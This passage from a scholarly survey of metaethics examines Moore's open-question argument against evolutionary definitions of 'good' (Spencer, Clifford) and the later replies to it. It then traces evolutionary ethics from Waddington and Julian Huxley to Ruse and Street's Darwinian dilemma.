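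Spencer's own chapter contains even better evidence that he did not take "better" to mean "more evolved". He asked there whether evolution had been a mistake, and said that every judgement about conduct depended on the answer. This is very nearly the question "This is more evolved, but is it good?", asked twenty-four years before Moore's book. A writer who thought the two terms meant the same would have had to regard the question as closed. In *Good and Bad Conduct* Spencer also compared moralists who value good conduct for its own sake to a miser who has forgotten what money is for. He recognised that other people's definitions could be empty, and objected that defining good conduct in terms of perfection indirectly defines it in terms of itself.

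Some passages favour Moore. Spencer began the chapter by looking for the essential meaning of "good", and he concluded that what people call good is "the relatively more evolved conduct". But this conclusion identifies the conduct people call good rather than defining the word, so it is better evidence that he held the criterion claim.

Moore's suspicion about evolution thus rests mainly on one careless paragraph. But Weinstein's defence also misdescribes Moore, who accused Spencer of confusing being more evolved, not mere survival, with goodness. Moore also said that Spencer's main view was that pleasure is the only good and evolution the best guide to getting it. In a note in *Deductive Hedonism and the Anxiety of Influence*, Weinstein (2000) calls this an uncharacteristic retreat. It is hardly a retreat, since Moore gave more space to Spencer's hedonism than to the paragraph about ethical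 sanction.

Showing that Spencer was a hedonist does not answer the charge that he took "good" to mean "pleasant". A person can believe that pleasure is the only good thing without believing that the two words mean the same. Sidgwick did, and Moore credited him with being the only moralist to have seen clearly that good is indefinable. In a lecture that Weinstein quotes, Sidgwick agreed with Spencer that pleasure is the ultimate good, but added that if "good" meant "pleasure", this would be a tautology and so could not be an ethical principle. Spencer could have accepted the correction and remained a hedonist. He would then have had to argue against people who think that knowledge or love is valuable in itself, and could not have told them that they were misusing a word.

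### Clifford and the criterion claim

Moore names Clifford once in the two chapters that contain his argument against naturalism. He says that naturalists replace ethics with some other science: psychology for Mill, sociology for "Professor Clifford", and physics for the physicist John Tyndall, who advised people to conform to the laws of matter. Moore does not quote Clifford or say which of his essays he had in mind. Moore had just defined naturalists as people who suppose that being good *means* having some natural property, so he was attributing such a definition to Clifford without giving any evidence.

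Moore could have applied his open-question argument to Clifford's 1875 lecture on right and wrong, which defined right actions as those that a well-instructed tribal self would like people to approve of. "A well-instructed tribal self would like people to approve of this, but is it right?" is an open question if "well-instructed" only means knowing what helps the tribe. A warrior may know that torturing prisoners helps his tribe and still wonder whether it is right. If "well-instructed" means having learned what is right, the question is closed, but the definition is circular. So the first stage of the argument works against Clifford if he was trying to say what the word "right" means. But he may only have been identifying which actions are right, and he went on to judge consciences by whether they gave the community an advantage, which is a criterion rather than a definition.

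The open-question argument works less well against Clifford's 1877 account, which reads more naturally as a generalisation about good actions than as a definition of "good". Moore thought that ethics should look for such generalisations, provided nobody mistakes them for definitions. If Clifford was offering a generalisation, the question "This is free action from within, but is it good?" can be open without counting against his essay.

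Moore said that there is no fallacy in holding that more evolved things are in fact better, or that evolution is a criterion of what is better. He also accepted that biology can help us find out what is possible and how to achieve it. But he thought that such a criterion would be nearly useless. To check that it was reliable, we would first have to work out which things are good without any help from evolution. Once we had done that, he thought it very unlikely that we would still need evolution to tell us how to get the most good.

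The second reason is too hasty. Chemists had to identify some acids by other means before they could know that litmus was reliable, but afterwards they could use it on unknown liquids. A sign is useful when it is easier to observe than the thing it indicates. If historians found that the more organised of two societies was the better one in every case they could judge, an archaeologist might learn something about the quality of life in a buried city by counting its kinds of workshop. But nobody has established such a regularity, and cases like that of the smugglers suggest that there isn't one.

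It is even less likely if there are several kinds of good thing, as Moore believed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought the greatest goods were the appreciation of beauty and personal love. Friendships may be as deep in a fishing village as in a capital city, so the number of occupations in a place would be a poor guide to how deep its friendships are.

Moore also tested whether a thing is good in itself by imagining a universe that contained nothing else. An evolutionary moralist might imagine a planet covered with intricate corals, whose parts all differ and all depend on one another, in a universe with no creature that can think or feel. If he finds this planet no better than bare rock, he values organisation only for what it leads to. If he finds it better, he has some reason to count organisation as good in itself, and the open-question argument does not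 rule this out.

Moore said much the same about Jeremy Bentham's principle that we should aim at the greatest happiness. He argued that if Bentham relied on a definition of "right" to support the principle, his reason was bad, but the principle might still be true. Likewise, people who believe that more organised societies are better only because they think that is what "better" means need a different reason for their belief. Spencer had offered one, the pleasantness of life. Clifford had offered another in 1875, the function of conscience. Clifford's reason never depended on the meaning of "good", so Moore's argument does not affect it.

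## Whether the open-question argument works: replies since 1939

Moore's open-question argument moves from an open question to a difference in meaning, and from there to a difference in property. Early critics mostly attacked the first step, but since the 1970s more critics have attacked the second.

### Frankena's charge

In "The Naturalistic Fallacy" (*Mind*, 1939), the American philosopher William Frankena pointed out that a hedonist who identifies goodness with pleasantness makes a mistake only if they are two properties. The hedonist and Moore disagree about exactly that, so Moore had to show that the definition was false before he could call it a fallacy, and by then the accusation would add nothing. Moore had used a remark of Bishop Butler's as the epigraph to *Principia Ethica*, "Everything is what it is, and not another thing." Frankena accepted the remark but thought it settled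 nothing, because if goodness is pleasantness, a hedonist who says so is not confusing it with another thing.

Moore argued that "This is pleasant, but is it good?" is an open question. A stubborn hedonist will reply that it only looks open. As Frankena saw it, Moore's side claims to see two properties where the hedonist sees one. Either Moore is imagining the second property or the hedonist is missing it, and neither can settle the matter by reporting what he sees.

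Some evidence still supports Moore. McPherson, in *Semantic Challenges to Normative Realism*, notes that philosophers have disagreed about whether pleasure is always good, which would be odd if "pleasure" and "good" meant the same thing. People also disagree about whether a specialised city is better than a group of farming villages, without accusing one another of misusing the word "better".

Moore later saw part of the problem himself. In his unfinished preface to a second edition, he noticed that he had used "naturalistic fallacy" for three different things: identifying goodness with something other than goodness, with something analysable, or with something natural or metaphysical. The first is always a mistake, but no hedonist would admit to making it. Showing that the other two are mistakes requires an argument. In his 1942 reply to his critics, Moore called his old account of natural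 properties "utterly silly and preposterous".

In "The Naturalistic Fallacy: The Logic of Its Refutation", the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior argued that Moore had exposed an inconsistency in some naturalists without disproving naturalism. Anyone who defines "better" as "more organised" cannot also claim to have discovered that more organised societies are better. Naturalists can escape Moore's argument by treating that claim as a truism, but hardly any evolutionary moralists were willing to do so, since they wanted to tell people something about how to live.

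### Definitions that people understand and still doubt

The open-question argument assumes that anyone who understands two expressions with the same meaning will see that they mean the same. The paradox of analysis, which C. H. Langford pressed against Moore in 1942, casts doubt on this. If an analysis is correct, its two sides have the same meaning, so it seems no more informative than "a brother is a brother". If it is more informative, the two sides must differ in meaning, and the analysis is false. Yet some analyses seem both correct and informative.

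A carpenter, for example, may have recognised and drawn circles all his life. Someone asks him whether a curve on a flat board, with every point the same distance from one fixed point, has to be a circle. He understands the question but may need a moment to answer it. The question feels open to him, although the description defines a circle. "This is *N*, but is it good?" might feel open in the same way.

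McPherson answers that convincing and informative analyses of important philosophical ideas are very rare, in ethics as elsewhere, so the history of such attempts seems to support Moore, even if his standard was too strict. The carpenter's doubt also goes away once he has tried the definition with a nail and a piece of string, whereas someone who wonders whether a more organised society is a better one has more reason to doubt it after thinking of a smuggling business with its own accountants. The paradox is a reason not to reject a definition quickly, but it gives little support to one that looks worse on reflection.

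Frank Jackson, an Australian philosopher, worked out a definition of moral terms that competent speakers could easily fail to recognise. He developed the view, moral functionalism, with Philip Pettit, and set it out at length in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998). It defines moral terms together, by their places in a theory:

1. Collect what people who understand moral words accept about them. McPherson lists three kinds of clause. Some connect ordinary situations with moral verdicts, such as "torturing someone for fun is wrong". Others connect moral terms with each other, and the rest connect moral judgements with motives, as when people who think an act right are usually inclined to do it.
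2. Let criticism and debate improve the collection until it is stable. Jackson called the result mature folk morality.
3. Put a variable in place of every moral word.
4. Identify goodness with whatever property fills the "good" place when the properties in all the places together make the theory true, or nearly true.

In a simplified version with only three moral words, the definition is:

x is good if and only if ∃*g* ∃*r* ∃*w* [*M*(*g*, *r*, *w*) and x has *g*]

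Here *M* is the mature theory with the variables *g*, *r* and *w* replacing "good", "right" and "wrong". No moral word remains on the right-hand side, so this is a definition in other terms. But a person can understand the word "good" without knowing which property fills the role, much as she can understand "the oldest house in the village" without knowing which house it is. That would explain why Moore's questions feel open.

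Organic advancement could fill the role only if it fitted the clauses, and it fits them badly. Ordinary morality counts cruelty as bad even where cruelty holds a society together, and counts a child's relief from pain as good even if the relief makes nothing more organised. A defender could hope that moral debate will eventually remove these clauses, but then the debate would determine which property fills the role, and biology would only describe that property afterwards.

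### Water, goodness and the Cornell realists

Jackson answered Moore by offering an analysis of "good". Other naturalists accept that "good" has no analysis but deny that this refutes naturalism. "This is water, but is it H2O?" is an open question in Moore's sense, since nobody can answer it from the meanings of the words, yet water is H2O. Philosophers call this a synthetic identity, and in the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained how such identities are possible. People use "water" for the stuff in their lakes and wells, whatever its inner nature turns out to be, and chemists find out what that nature is.

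Nicholas Sturgeon, Richard Boyd and David Brink applied this to ethics in the 1980s. Philosophers call them the Cornell realists, after the university where Sturgeon and Boyd taught and Brink had studied. According to *Kinds and their Terms* (2009), the sustained case for treating moral kinds as kinds that science can investigate comes from three works, one by each of them.

Sturgeon argued that moral properties explain events. Historians ask why a strong movement against slavery arose when it did, and part of the answer may be that slavery in the Americas was worse than most earlier forms. If so, its badness helped cause the movement, and we expect natural properties to have effects. A critic can reply that it was the suffering that had this effect, and that calling slavery bad only adds our verdict. Sturgeon would have answered that the badness consisted partly in the suffering, as heat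 consists in the motion of molecules.

Brink came closer to the Victorians. In 1984 he suggested that moral properties are those that bear on "the maintenance and flourishing of human organisms". He took flourishing to include survival, well-being, the satisfaction of various wants, and distinctively human capacities. Horgan and Timmons (1996) quote the passage at length in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*.

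Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, gave the fullest account of how "good" could name a natural property that its users had not identified. On his theory, a word refers to a kind of thing when causal connections between them tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that kind. Biologists before Darwin believed God had planned every species, but they were still referring to real species, because dissection and observation kept leading them to correct what they said. Similarly, people who think goodness is whatever God wills may still be referring to a natural property, as long as experience of human needs keeps influencing what they call good.

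Boyd thought that goodness, like health, is a cluster of features. A healthy person has features such as a normal temperature, a good appetite and steady energy, which go together because each helps to maintain the others. Doctors have to discover what belongs in the cluster, and some cases will remain borderline however much they learn. For goodness, Boyd's cluster consists of things that satisfy important human needs, probably including love and friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, art and physical recreation. In moderation these support one another, and practices such as mutual respect, political democracy and access to education help to hold them together. An action or policy is good to the extent that it helps people get these things or strengthens whatever keeps them in balance. Boyd offered this account as a worked example, without trying to prove it, to show that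 moral realism was worth taking seriously.

Boyd's account partly resembles Clifford's integration and Stephen's social health. But Boyd wanted the satisfactions of human needs to be integrated, so a gang is not better merely because its members depend closely on one another.

### What an identity with organic advancement would need

Synthetic identities show that Moore's second move is invalid as a general rule. They don't show that any particular identity is true, any more than the success of "water is H2O" shows that water is alcohol. Boyd listed five conditions that a naturalist account of moral knowledge must meet, and they convert readily into tests for someone who says that goodness is organic advancement:

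1. People's early moral beliefs must have been accurate enough about organisation for later experience to improve them.
2. Observation must be able to correct claims about organisation, as it corrects claims in chemistry.
3. There must be a reason why goodness needs a definition that people discover instead of one that they lay down. Organisation would have to be a real unity that explains things, and not just a list of features that somebody found impressive.
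4. Organisation must have influenced how people use the word "good", so that over time they tended to apply it to what was more organised.
5. Where it is unclear whether something is good, the nature of organisation must explain why.

Organic advancement has a hard time meeting the second and third tests. Biologists measure organisation in several ways that give different rankings, and Clifford's six marks do not reliably rise together. The features of health form a cluster because they sustain one another, but nobody has shown that the marks of organisation do the same.

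The fourth test counts most heavily against defining the good as organic advancement. People usually call something good because of a benefit, such as ending a famine, curing a child or giving someone a fair hearing. Few people start calling a change good when it increases organisation without any such benefit, as when a factory divides a varied job into forty dull ones. Boyd answered this test for his own cluster by arguing that evolution and basic psychology make it no accident that people can recognise many of their own and others' needs. There is no comparable reason to expect people to notice, and be guided by, the number of different parts in their society. Fitness does better on the second and third tests, since biologists know fairly well what it is, but it fails the fourth even more clearly.

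### Moral Twin Earth

Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons think that even Boyd's version fails, whatever natural property he chooses. They adapted a thought experiment of Putnam's. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes, which the inhabitants call "water", has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Putnam judged that their word refers to XYZ and ours to H2O. If an Earthling says "My glass is full of water" and a visitor from Twin Earth says that it is not, they aren't disagreeing, because each uses "water" for a different substance.

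The moral version, as McPherson sets it out, runs as follows:

1. Grant Boyd's theory. On Earth a single natural property regulates the use of "good", and it is a property of producing the best consequences.
2. On Moral Twin Earth people use "good" just as we do when they deliberate, advise and criticise. But a different property regulates their use, one that includes absolute prohibitions on acts such as breaking a promise.
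3. By Boyd's theory, the two words refer to different properties.
4. So when an Earthling says that breaking a certain promise is good and a Twin says that it is not, they should be talking past each other, as with "water".
5. But they seem to be really disagreeing. Boyd's theory of what "good" refers to must therefore be wrong.

The thought experiment works equally well with other properties. Suppose organisation regulates the use of "good" on Earth, and the relief of suffering regulates it on the twin planet. An envoy from Earth says it would be good to merge the Twins' villages into one specialised city. The Twins say it would not be good, because people would be miserable there. If "good" worked like "water" in both languages, an interpreter could end the quarrel by explaining that each side had spoken truly in its own language. But the two sides would go on quarrelling about the villages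 even after hearing this explanation.

Horgan and Timmons suspect that such cases also occur on Earth. They quote Putnam on his colleague Robert Nozick, who held that all government spending on welfare is morally impermissible. Both men were well informed and had thought hard about the question. If different standards regulated their use of moral words, Boyd's theory would imply that they had never contradicted each other.

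Some critics doubt the intuition in the fifth step. David Merli asks us to imagine the people of both planets at the end of moral inquiry, each side with what it takes to be decisive answers to everything the other says. Neither can persuade the other, and Merli thinks we might then wonder whether they share a subject. McPherson says the phrase "end of inquiry" is ambiguous. If it means only that people have stopped arguing, effective propaganda could have stopped them, and they might still share a subject. If it means the end of *ideal* inquiry, the two peoples will presumably also disagree about what is ideal. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* also defends the argument against realists who say we should overrule our intuitions and accept that the two peoples do not disagree.

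David Copp has suggested a better reply, that people can disagree without using a word in the same sense. The envoy wants a city and the Twins want their villages, and they can't both have their way. This naturally explains why they still disagree after an interpreter has explained that they mean different things by "good." But, as McPherson notes, the reply may concede what matters most about moral language. If the real dispute is over what to do, a theory of which property "good" names leaves it out.

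Other realists change the theory of reference. Mark van Roojen proposes that some properties are "reference magnets", real divisions in nature that words tend to refer to, so speakers on both planets could be talking about the same property. Geoff Sayre-McCord, in *Good on Twin Earth*, argues that moral terms refer to moral kinds, and that we find out what these are through moral thinking rather than by deferring to scientists. An evolutionary moralist who accepted Sayre-McCord's view would have to stop treating what goodness is as a question for biology.

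Jackson's definition is open to the same attack. If two planets arrive at different mature moralities, different properties may fill the role of "good" on each. Elliott and Isserow reply that disagreement between communities creates no special problem for naturalists who offer analyses of moral terms.

### What speakers and philosophers think

Much of this debate depends on what ordinary people would say, and psychologists and philosophers have started to ask them. Wisdom (2021), in *A dose of reality for moral twin earth*, tested the assumption that English speakers treat words like "water" as Putnam described, as names for one kind of stuff in every possible situation. Speakers were less uniform than Horgan and Timmons's argument requires, which weakens the contrast between "water" and "good". This helps Boyd, but it also raises a problem for him, because he modelled his account of "good"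 on the same view of "water".

Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe tested the last step of the argument more directly in 2018. They described two speakers who gave conflicting moral verdicts and asked people whether the speakers disagreed and whether at least one had to be wrong. In some cases, people said the speakers disagreed but neither had to be wrong. If two speakers can disagree without either being wrong, the feeling that Earthlings and Twins disagree is weaker evidence than it seems for the claim that their words have the same meaning.

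People's general views about morality also seem to vary. According to Beebe's *How Different Kinds of Disagreement Impact Folk Metaethical Judgments*, Goodwin and Darley found in 2008 that people regard ethical statements as almost as objective as scientific ones, though this varied considerably between individuals and issues. Critics had doubted that earlier studies measured the right thing, so Pölzler and Wright (2019) used a new design in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*. Most of their participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. These results bear on what people mean or presuppose when they argue, but they can't show whether goodness is a natural property, just as a poll in 1700 could not have shown what water is made of.

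Philosophers are divided too, and naturalism is far from a consensus view. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020, the latest in the PhilPapers series, show that 62% of 1,719 respondents accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. In 2009 the figures were 56% and 28% of 931 respondents, from a narrower group of departments. Daily Nous' *What Philosophers Believe* reports that when respondents in 2020 chose among more specific theories, naturalist realism came narrowly ahead of non-naturalist realism and constructivism. It also reports a shift since 2009 towards the view that moral judgements do not state facts.

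### Parfit: facts of the wrong kind

Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher, thought that synthetic identities were no help to naturalists, because some things are too different to be identical. In *On What Matters* (2011) he allowed that heat might have turned out to be many things besides molecular motion, but not a shade of blue. He thought natural facts were also too different from normative facts, which are facts about what we ought to do or have reason to do. In one of his cases, you are in a burning hotel and can save your life only by jumping into a canal. It is a natural fact that jumping would save you. Parfit held that it is a further fact that you ought to jump, and that science could never show the two facts to be the same.

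Parfit also tried to explain where the comparison with heat fails. Before anyone knew about molecules, people could think of heat as the property, whatever it is, that melts solids and burns skin. That idea left open which property heat is, and physicists found the answer. Parfit thought that the idea of being right leaves no such question for scientists to answer.

Jackson defined goodness as the property, whatever it is, that plays a certain role in our moral thinking. He also argued directly that moral properties are natural properties. Two things that are alike in every natural respect can't differ morally, so any moral property will match some natural property, however complicated, in every possible case. Jackson held that properties which match in every possible case are the same property. An evolutionary moralist could use this argument to turn a criterion of goodness into a definition,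 provided that the criterion held in every possible case. Parfit denied that perfect matching is enough. "Being the only even prime" and "being the positive square root of 4" pick out the same number in every possible case, yet they seem to attribute different properties to it.

Parfit's objection depends heavily on the impression that natural and normative facts are too different to be the same, and naturalists reply that such impressions have misled people before. It's also hard to believe that a pain could be an event in the brain. Yetter-Chappell and Chappell (2012), in *Mind-Body Meets Metaethics*, explore this parallel and use work on the mind to suggest answers for the moral naturalist. Some of the apparent difference may come from vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a proposal to define a natural fact as one that people state in natural or descriptive terms.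 On that definition, nothing obvious prevents a single fact from having both a natural and a moral description.

Still, Parfit identified something that anyone who defines the good as organic advancement has to explain. Being told that a society has become more organised gives people no reason to act unless they already care about what organisation brings. If goodness were the same property as organisation, being told that the society had become better should leave us equally unmoved.

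### Expressivism and the new open question

Expressivists explain that gap differently. They hold that moral words mainly express attitudes, and that people who call something good are approving of it or commending it. A. J. Ayer defended a simple version in 1936, and C. L. Stevenson a more careful one soon afterwards. On this view, "This is more organised, but is it good?" stays open because the first half describes the thing and the second asks whether to favour it. Expressivists can therefore say in advance why every purely descriptive definition will fail, whereas Moore had to test definitions one at a time.

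They can explain Moral Twin Earth as well, and R. M. Hare had a version of it as early as 1952. He imagined a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals, where the most general word of commendation is also "good". The islanders apply it to bold men who collect more scalps than average, and the missionary applies it to people who are meek and gentle. If "good" meant whatever each side applied it to, they would not be disagreeing. Hare thought they obviously do disagree, because both use the word to commend.

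Expressivism has a well-known difficulty, which McPherson says still troubles its defenders. It has to explain why this argument is valid: lying is wrong; if lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong; so getting your little brother to lie is wrong. The argument is valid only if "wrong" means the same in both premises, but a person who asserts only the second premise need not disapprove of lying at all. Expressivists have offered several solutions, all more complicated than the original idea.

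An expressivist can value organic advancement as much as Clifford did, but she will say that she is commending a way of living. She will have to recommend it to people who prefer a quieter life, and she can't tell them that they have misunderstood the word "good".

A recent exchange has extended Moore's question to realists of every kind. Williamson (2025), in *Good as usual*, argues that values are much like other features of reality, and that we can know and describe them in similar ways. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, accepts that there are facts about value and that we know many of them, but denies that knowing them settles what to do. He imagines someone who knows that she ought to kill one person to save five. She also knows that she ought-Twin not to kill, where ought-Twin is another property, named after Horgan and Timmons's usage. She can then ask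 whether to do what she ought or what she ought-Twin to do. Telling her that she ought to do what she ought doesn't help, because she also ought-Twin to do what she ought-Twin.

It also doesn't help if one of the properties marks a more natural division of the world than the other. Clarke-Doane borrows an example from Matti Eklund, in which two communities use "tasty" for different foods, and one community's favourites all contain a certain chemical element. That community's word marks the more natural division, but its members don't have better taste as a result. This should worry anyone who hoped that organisation would turn out to be a deep feature of nature and therefore worth pursuing.

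Many people will doubt that the new question makes sense. A man who agrees that he ought, everything considered, to stay with a sick friend, but still asks whether to do so, sounds weak-willed or confused. Clarke-Doane considers the reply that knowing what we ought to do *is* settling what to do. He answers that if this is a further factual claim, a twin version of it will raise the same question, and if it expresses a commitment, the expressivist was right. Even if he is correct, this does not help Moore, because the argument applies equally to natural and non-natural goodness.

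### What survives against an evolutionary definition

The claim that "good" means "more organised" remains hard to defend despite these replies. The paradox of analysis shows that a correct definition can surprise us, but competent speakers who think about this one find more and more cases where only one of the two terms applies. Jackson's method would allow goodness to be a surprising property, but it gives no reason to think that property is organisation.

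Someone who says that goodness *turned out to be* organic advancement is less vulnerable to Moore's argument but has more to prove. Chemists could analyse water because they already had samples that everyone agreed were water. The samples here are things that people recognise as good before they hear any theory, such as kindness, recovery from illness and a fair trial. A successful theory may persuade us to reject a few samples, as mineralogists rejected fool's gold. We can't reject most of them, because then nothing would connect the theory with what people had been calling good.

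This defeats the main purpose of an evolutionary moralist's definition, which was to let him infer "better" from "more evolved" without arguing about particular cases. But Moore's complaint about the criterion applies here too, because nobody could establish the identity without first judging, on other grounds, which societies and lives are good.

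## Evolutionary and biological definitions of good after Moore (1942 to the present)

Biologists, not philosophers, revived evolutionary ethics in Britain after Moore. The Cambridge embryologist C. H. Waddington argued in *Nature* in 1941 that science can help settle what is good by finding the direction of evolution. According to the blog essay *Waddington, Science, and Ethics* (2019), the editor invited other well-known people to comment, and the discussion became the book *Science and Ethics* in 1942.

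Waddington was answering people who thought that moral judgements could not be true. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, for example, held that "killing is evil" is only the command "do not kill" worded as a statement. Waddington thought that a moral judgement is more like a statement about diet, such as "human beings must have 7 milligrams of vitamin C a day and should have 100". W. G. de Burgh, one of the commentators, replied that a father short of vitamin C may have a duty to go without it so that his children get enough. The father can learn from the dietary statement what his health requires, but he cannot learn from it whether he should put his health first.

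### Waddington and the direction of evolution

Waddington's main argument has four steps:

1. Small children learn moral rules from experience. A child who attacks his mother finds that she restrains him or disapproves.
2. These rules reflect what society needs in order to exist, since it could not survive uncontrolled aggression.
3. Societies also develop, and their moral beliefs help to move them in a certain direction.
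4. The real good, for the world as a whole, is therefore whatever the course of evolution shows to have been effective.

Waddington supported this by comparing the study of morality with the study of eating. Someone who studied eating as hedonists study morality might conclude that food is whatever satisfies hunger. A physiologist asks instead what food does for growth, and gets an answer that holds for people with very different diets. Waddington wanted to ask in the same way what goodness does for evolution. His comparison has the same weakness as Clifford's comparison of conscience with taste: we care what food does for growth because we already want to be healthy.

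The other commentators concentrated on the fourth step. Waddington had written that T. H. Huxley was wrong to find the course of evolution morally offensive. W. R. Matthews, the Dean of St Paul's, asked how Waddington could have checked this if the direction of evolution was itself the standard. The philosopher Susan Stebbing added that on Waddington's definition, calling evolution offensive or admirable would make no sense, however bloody it had been. Waddington had also pointed out that later animals have most of the capacities of earlier ones and more besides. C. E. M. Joad answered that a snowball rolling downhill also contains its earlier stages, and may be heading for a precipice. In September 1941, when a victory for Hitler was quite possible, A. D. Ritchie asked whether such a victory would show which way evolution was going.

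In C. S. Lewis's novel *That Hideous Strength*, a villain called Frost quotes Waddington's article to argue that it makes no sense to call the direction of evolution bad.

### Broad's criticism

The physicist J. D. Bernal, quoted in a contemporary review of *Science and Ethics*, took Waddington to be "defining objective Good". The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad, who chaired a meeting in May 1942 at which Waddington defended his views, was less sure. In *The Relations Between Science and Ethics*, Broad (1942) pointed out that Waddington seemed to contradict himself. Waddington had said that goodness can be defined only by using another moral word, but had also called it a causal property, which ought to be definable in other terms.

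Broad suggested that Waddington had confused goodness with a "good-making characteristic". A joke may be good because it is surprising, but goodness is not the same as being surprising. Waddington could say that goodness cannot be analysed, and that only a tendency to maintain or further the evolution of human society makes anything good. Waddington accepted the distinction, and so replaced the definition claim with a strong form of the criterion claim. It is strong because a good-making characteristic explains why something is good, whereas litmus shows that something is an acid without explaining why.

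Broad then asked how anyone could know that this was the only good-making characteristic. We would first have to recognise goodness in some cases without using the theory, as Moore had said of any evolutionary criterion. Broad thought it ridiculous to suppose that we do this by sense-perception or introspection. If he was right, the natural sciences could not establish Waddington's criterion even if it was correct.

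Broad also separated the theory's historical claims from its ethical one. Waddington held that social relations have changed mostly in one direction, and that the main cause is people's moral beliefs, feelings and practices. Those are claims about history or psychology. He also made the ethical claim that a moral belief is correct if it helps to keep society moving in the same direction. Broad could find no reason to believe this, since it did not follow from the history and was not self-evident. He suspected that the word "evolution" had made it look plausible, because people take the word to imply change for the better. He therefore spoke only of a "persistent and predominant direction of change", a wording that removes most of the claim's appeal.

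His last example was a person with a limited income choosing between a pension for his old nurse and a better education for his gifted son. The direction of social change throughout history does not help this person decide. Waddington answered that every moral criterion is hard to apply. Broad replied that some are harder to apply than others, since a utilitarian could at least compare how much happiness each choice would bring.

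Waddington tried again in *The Ethical Animal* (1960). He now proposed a test for *beliefs* about goodness and insisted that he was not describing goodness itself. He called a belief "wise" if it did enough to help evolution advance. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky had objected that people will always claim the right to question whether evolution is taking them in a wise direction. Waddington answered that in his sense of the word they could not, because evolutionary advance was wise by definition. But a brutal creed would then be wise if it did enough to help evolution advance, and people could still ask whether to live by it.

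### Julian Huxley's improvement

Julian Huxley (1943) gave a more careful version of the theory in *Evolutionary ethics*, his Romanes lecture, delivered in Oxford on 11 June 1943. Fifty years earlier, his grandfather T. H. Huxley had used the same lecture series to attack the idea that evolution is a moral guide. Julian Huxley had commented on Waddington's article. He agreed with much of it, but warned that most evolutionary trends are irrelevant to progress or opposed to it.

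Huxley therefore needed a way to pick out the trends that count. He proposed that progress is the capacity to reach a higher degree of organisation "without closing the door to a further advance". This improves on organisation alone as a criterion. An ant colony is intricately organised, but Huxley thought insects had reached a dead end, while humans could go on changing through their culture. Clifford had valued plasticity in 1868 for a similar reason. Huxley concluded that it is right to realise new possibilities in evolution, especially those that people value for their own sake, and to respect individuals and help them develop fully.

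A Gifford lecture called *Science and Ethics* accepts Huxley's principles as admirable but denies that they come from biology. It objects that we might as well imitate insects, which were here long before us and may well outlast us. Huxley answered that insects had stopped advancing, but that is a criticism only to someone who already prefers change to stability. His list also gives a special place to things people "value for their own sake", but no fact about the direction of evolution shows that these matter more than other new possibilities, such as new diseases.

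Broad reviewed Huxley's Romanes lecture in the journal *Mind* in 1944. He granted that the facts of evolution bear on the consequences of our actions, and therefore on what is good as a means. Anyone deciding whether to adopt a policy should know, for example, if it will make a population more prone to inherited disease. But he denied that any amount of such knowledge could establish which states of affairs are good in themselves. Someone who thinks a varied society is worth having only if its members are happy can accept all of Huxley's facts about evolution and still disagree with him about what is good.

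His earlier question to Waddington applies to Huxley too. Huxley, a liberal who admired art, science and personal freedom, had in effect decided which things were good before he looked through the history of life for a trend that led to them.

### Wilson, Ruse and the loss of the definition

In the last chapter of *Sociobiology* (1975), the entomologist E. O. Wilson suggested that it might be time to take ethics temporarily out of the hands of philosophers and have it "biologicized". Wilson had better biology than Huxley, because in 1964 W. D. Hamilton had shown how selection can favour an animal that gives up offspring of its own to help its relatives. This happens when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is ½, so a bird that gives up one chick to help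 a sister raise three more spreads its genes, since ½ × 3 is greater than 1, but it would not if the sister raised only one more.

This supported the origin claim, but biologists disagreed about what else it supported. According to *The Evolutionary Ethics of E. O. Wilson* in The New Atlantis, Wilson belonged to two camps. He thought biology could help us improve our ethics, for example by showing why people who evolved to deal with local and immediate threats needed a new sense of responsibility for the environment. He also thought our belief that morality binds us objectively was an illusion produced by our genes.

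Wilson put forward the second view in 1986 with the philosopher Michael Ruse. In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, they complained that philosophers treat the premises of ethics as independent of human evolution, like mathematical truths. Elsewhere they called ethics an illusion that natural selection produced to make us cooperate. Ruse (2009) used this remark as an epigraph in *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics*.

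By "illusion" Ruse meant the belief that our disapproval of cruelty reflects something outside us. He accepted that the disapproval is real, and he did not mean that people should stop feeling it. He argued that selection would have given our ancestors these feelings whether or not there were any moral facts, because groups of cooperating people did well. The feelings work better if we take them to be objective, since someone who thinks his sense of duty is only a feeling has less reason to resist cheating when he would gain from it.

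Critics objected that selection also gave us the ability to see oncoming trains, which are real. Ruse replied that we would not have evolved to see such things if there were nothing to see, whereas our moral beliefs would be the same without moral facts. This reply is persuasive if moral facts are something beyond the natural facts, as Moore thought. It is less persuasive against someone who says that the badness of an injury consists partly in the pain, because pain did affect how our ancestors behaved.

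Ruse therefore kept the origin claim and rejected the definition claim. In *Building blocks of morality*, Ruse (2020) explains that he rejects the older evolutionary ethics because it finds value in the process that produced us, whereas Darwin's theory gives that process no direction. He accepted that his own view makes morality relative to human nature. He used Darwin's example of people who had evolved like bees, though Darwin had not concluded from it, as Ruse did, that there are no moral facts.

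### Street's dilemma

The American philosopher Sharon Street made the most influential argument of this kind in "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006). She argues against realists about value, who in her sense hold that some things are good or bad independently of what anyone values, approves of or takes to be a reason.

Street began with the premise that natural selection has had an enormous influence on these attitudes. Nearly everyone thinks that we have a reason to do what helps us survive, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that kindness deserves kindness in return. Creatures who thought the opposite would have left few descendants. She argued that selection shaped basic tendencies to feel drawn to some things and repelled by others, and that culture and reasoning built on those tendencies. She did not claim that there is a gene for each belief.

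Street then asked realists how this influence is related to the independent truth about value. If they say it isn't, then selection shaped our beliefs in ways that had nothing to do with their truth, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if those beliefs had ended up correct. She compared this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat.

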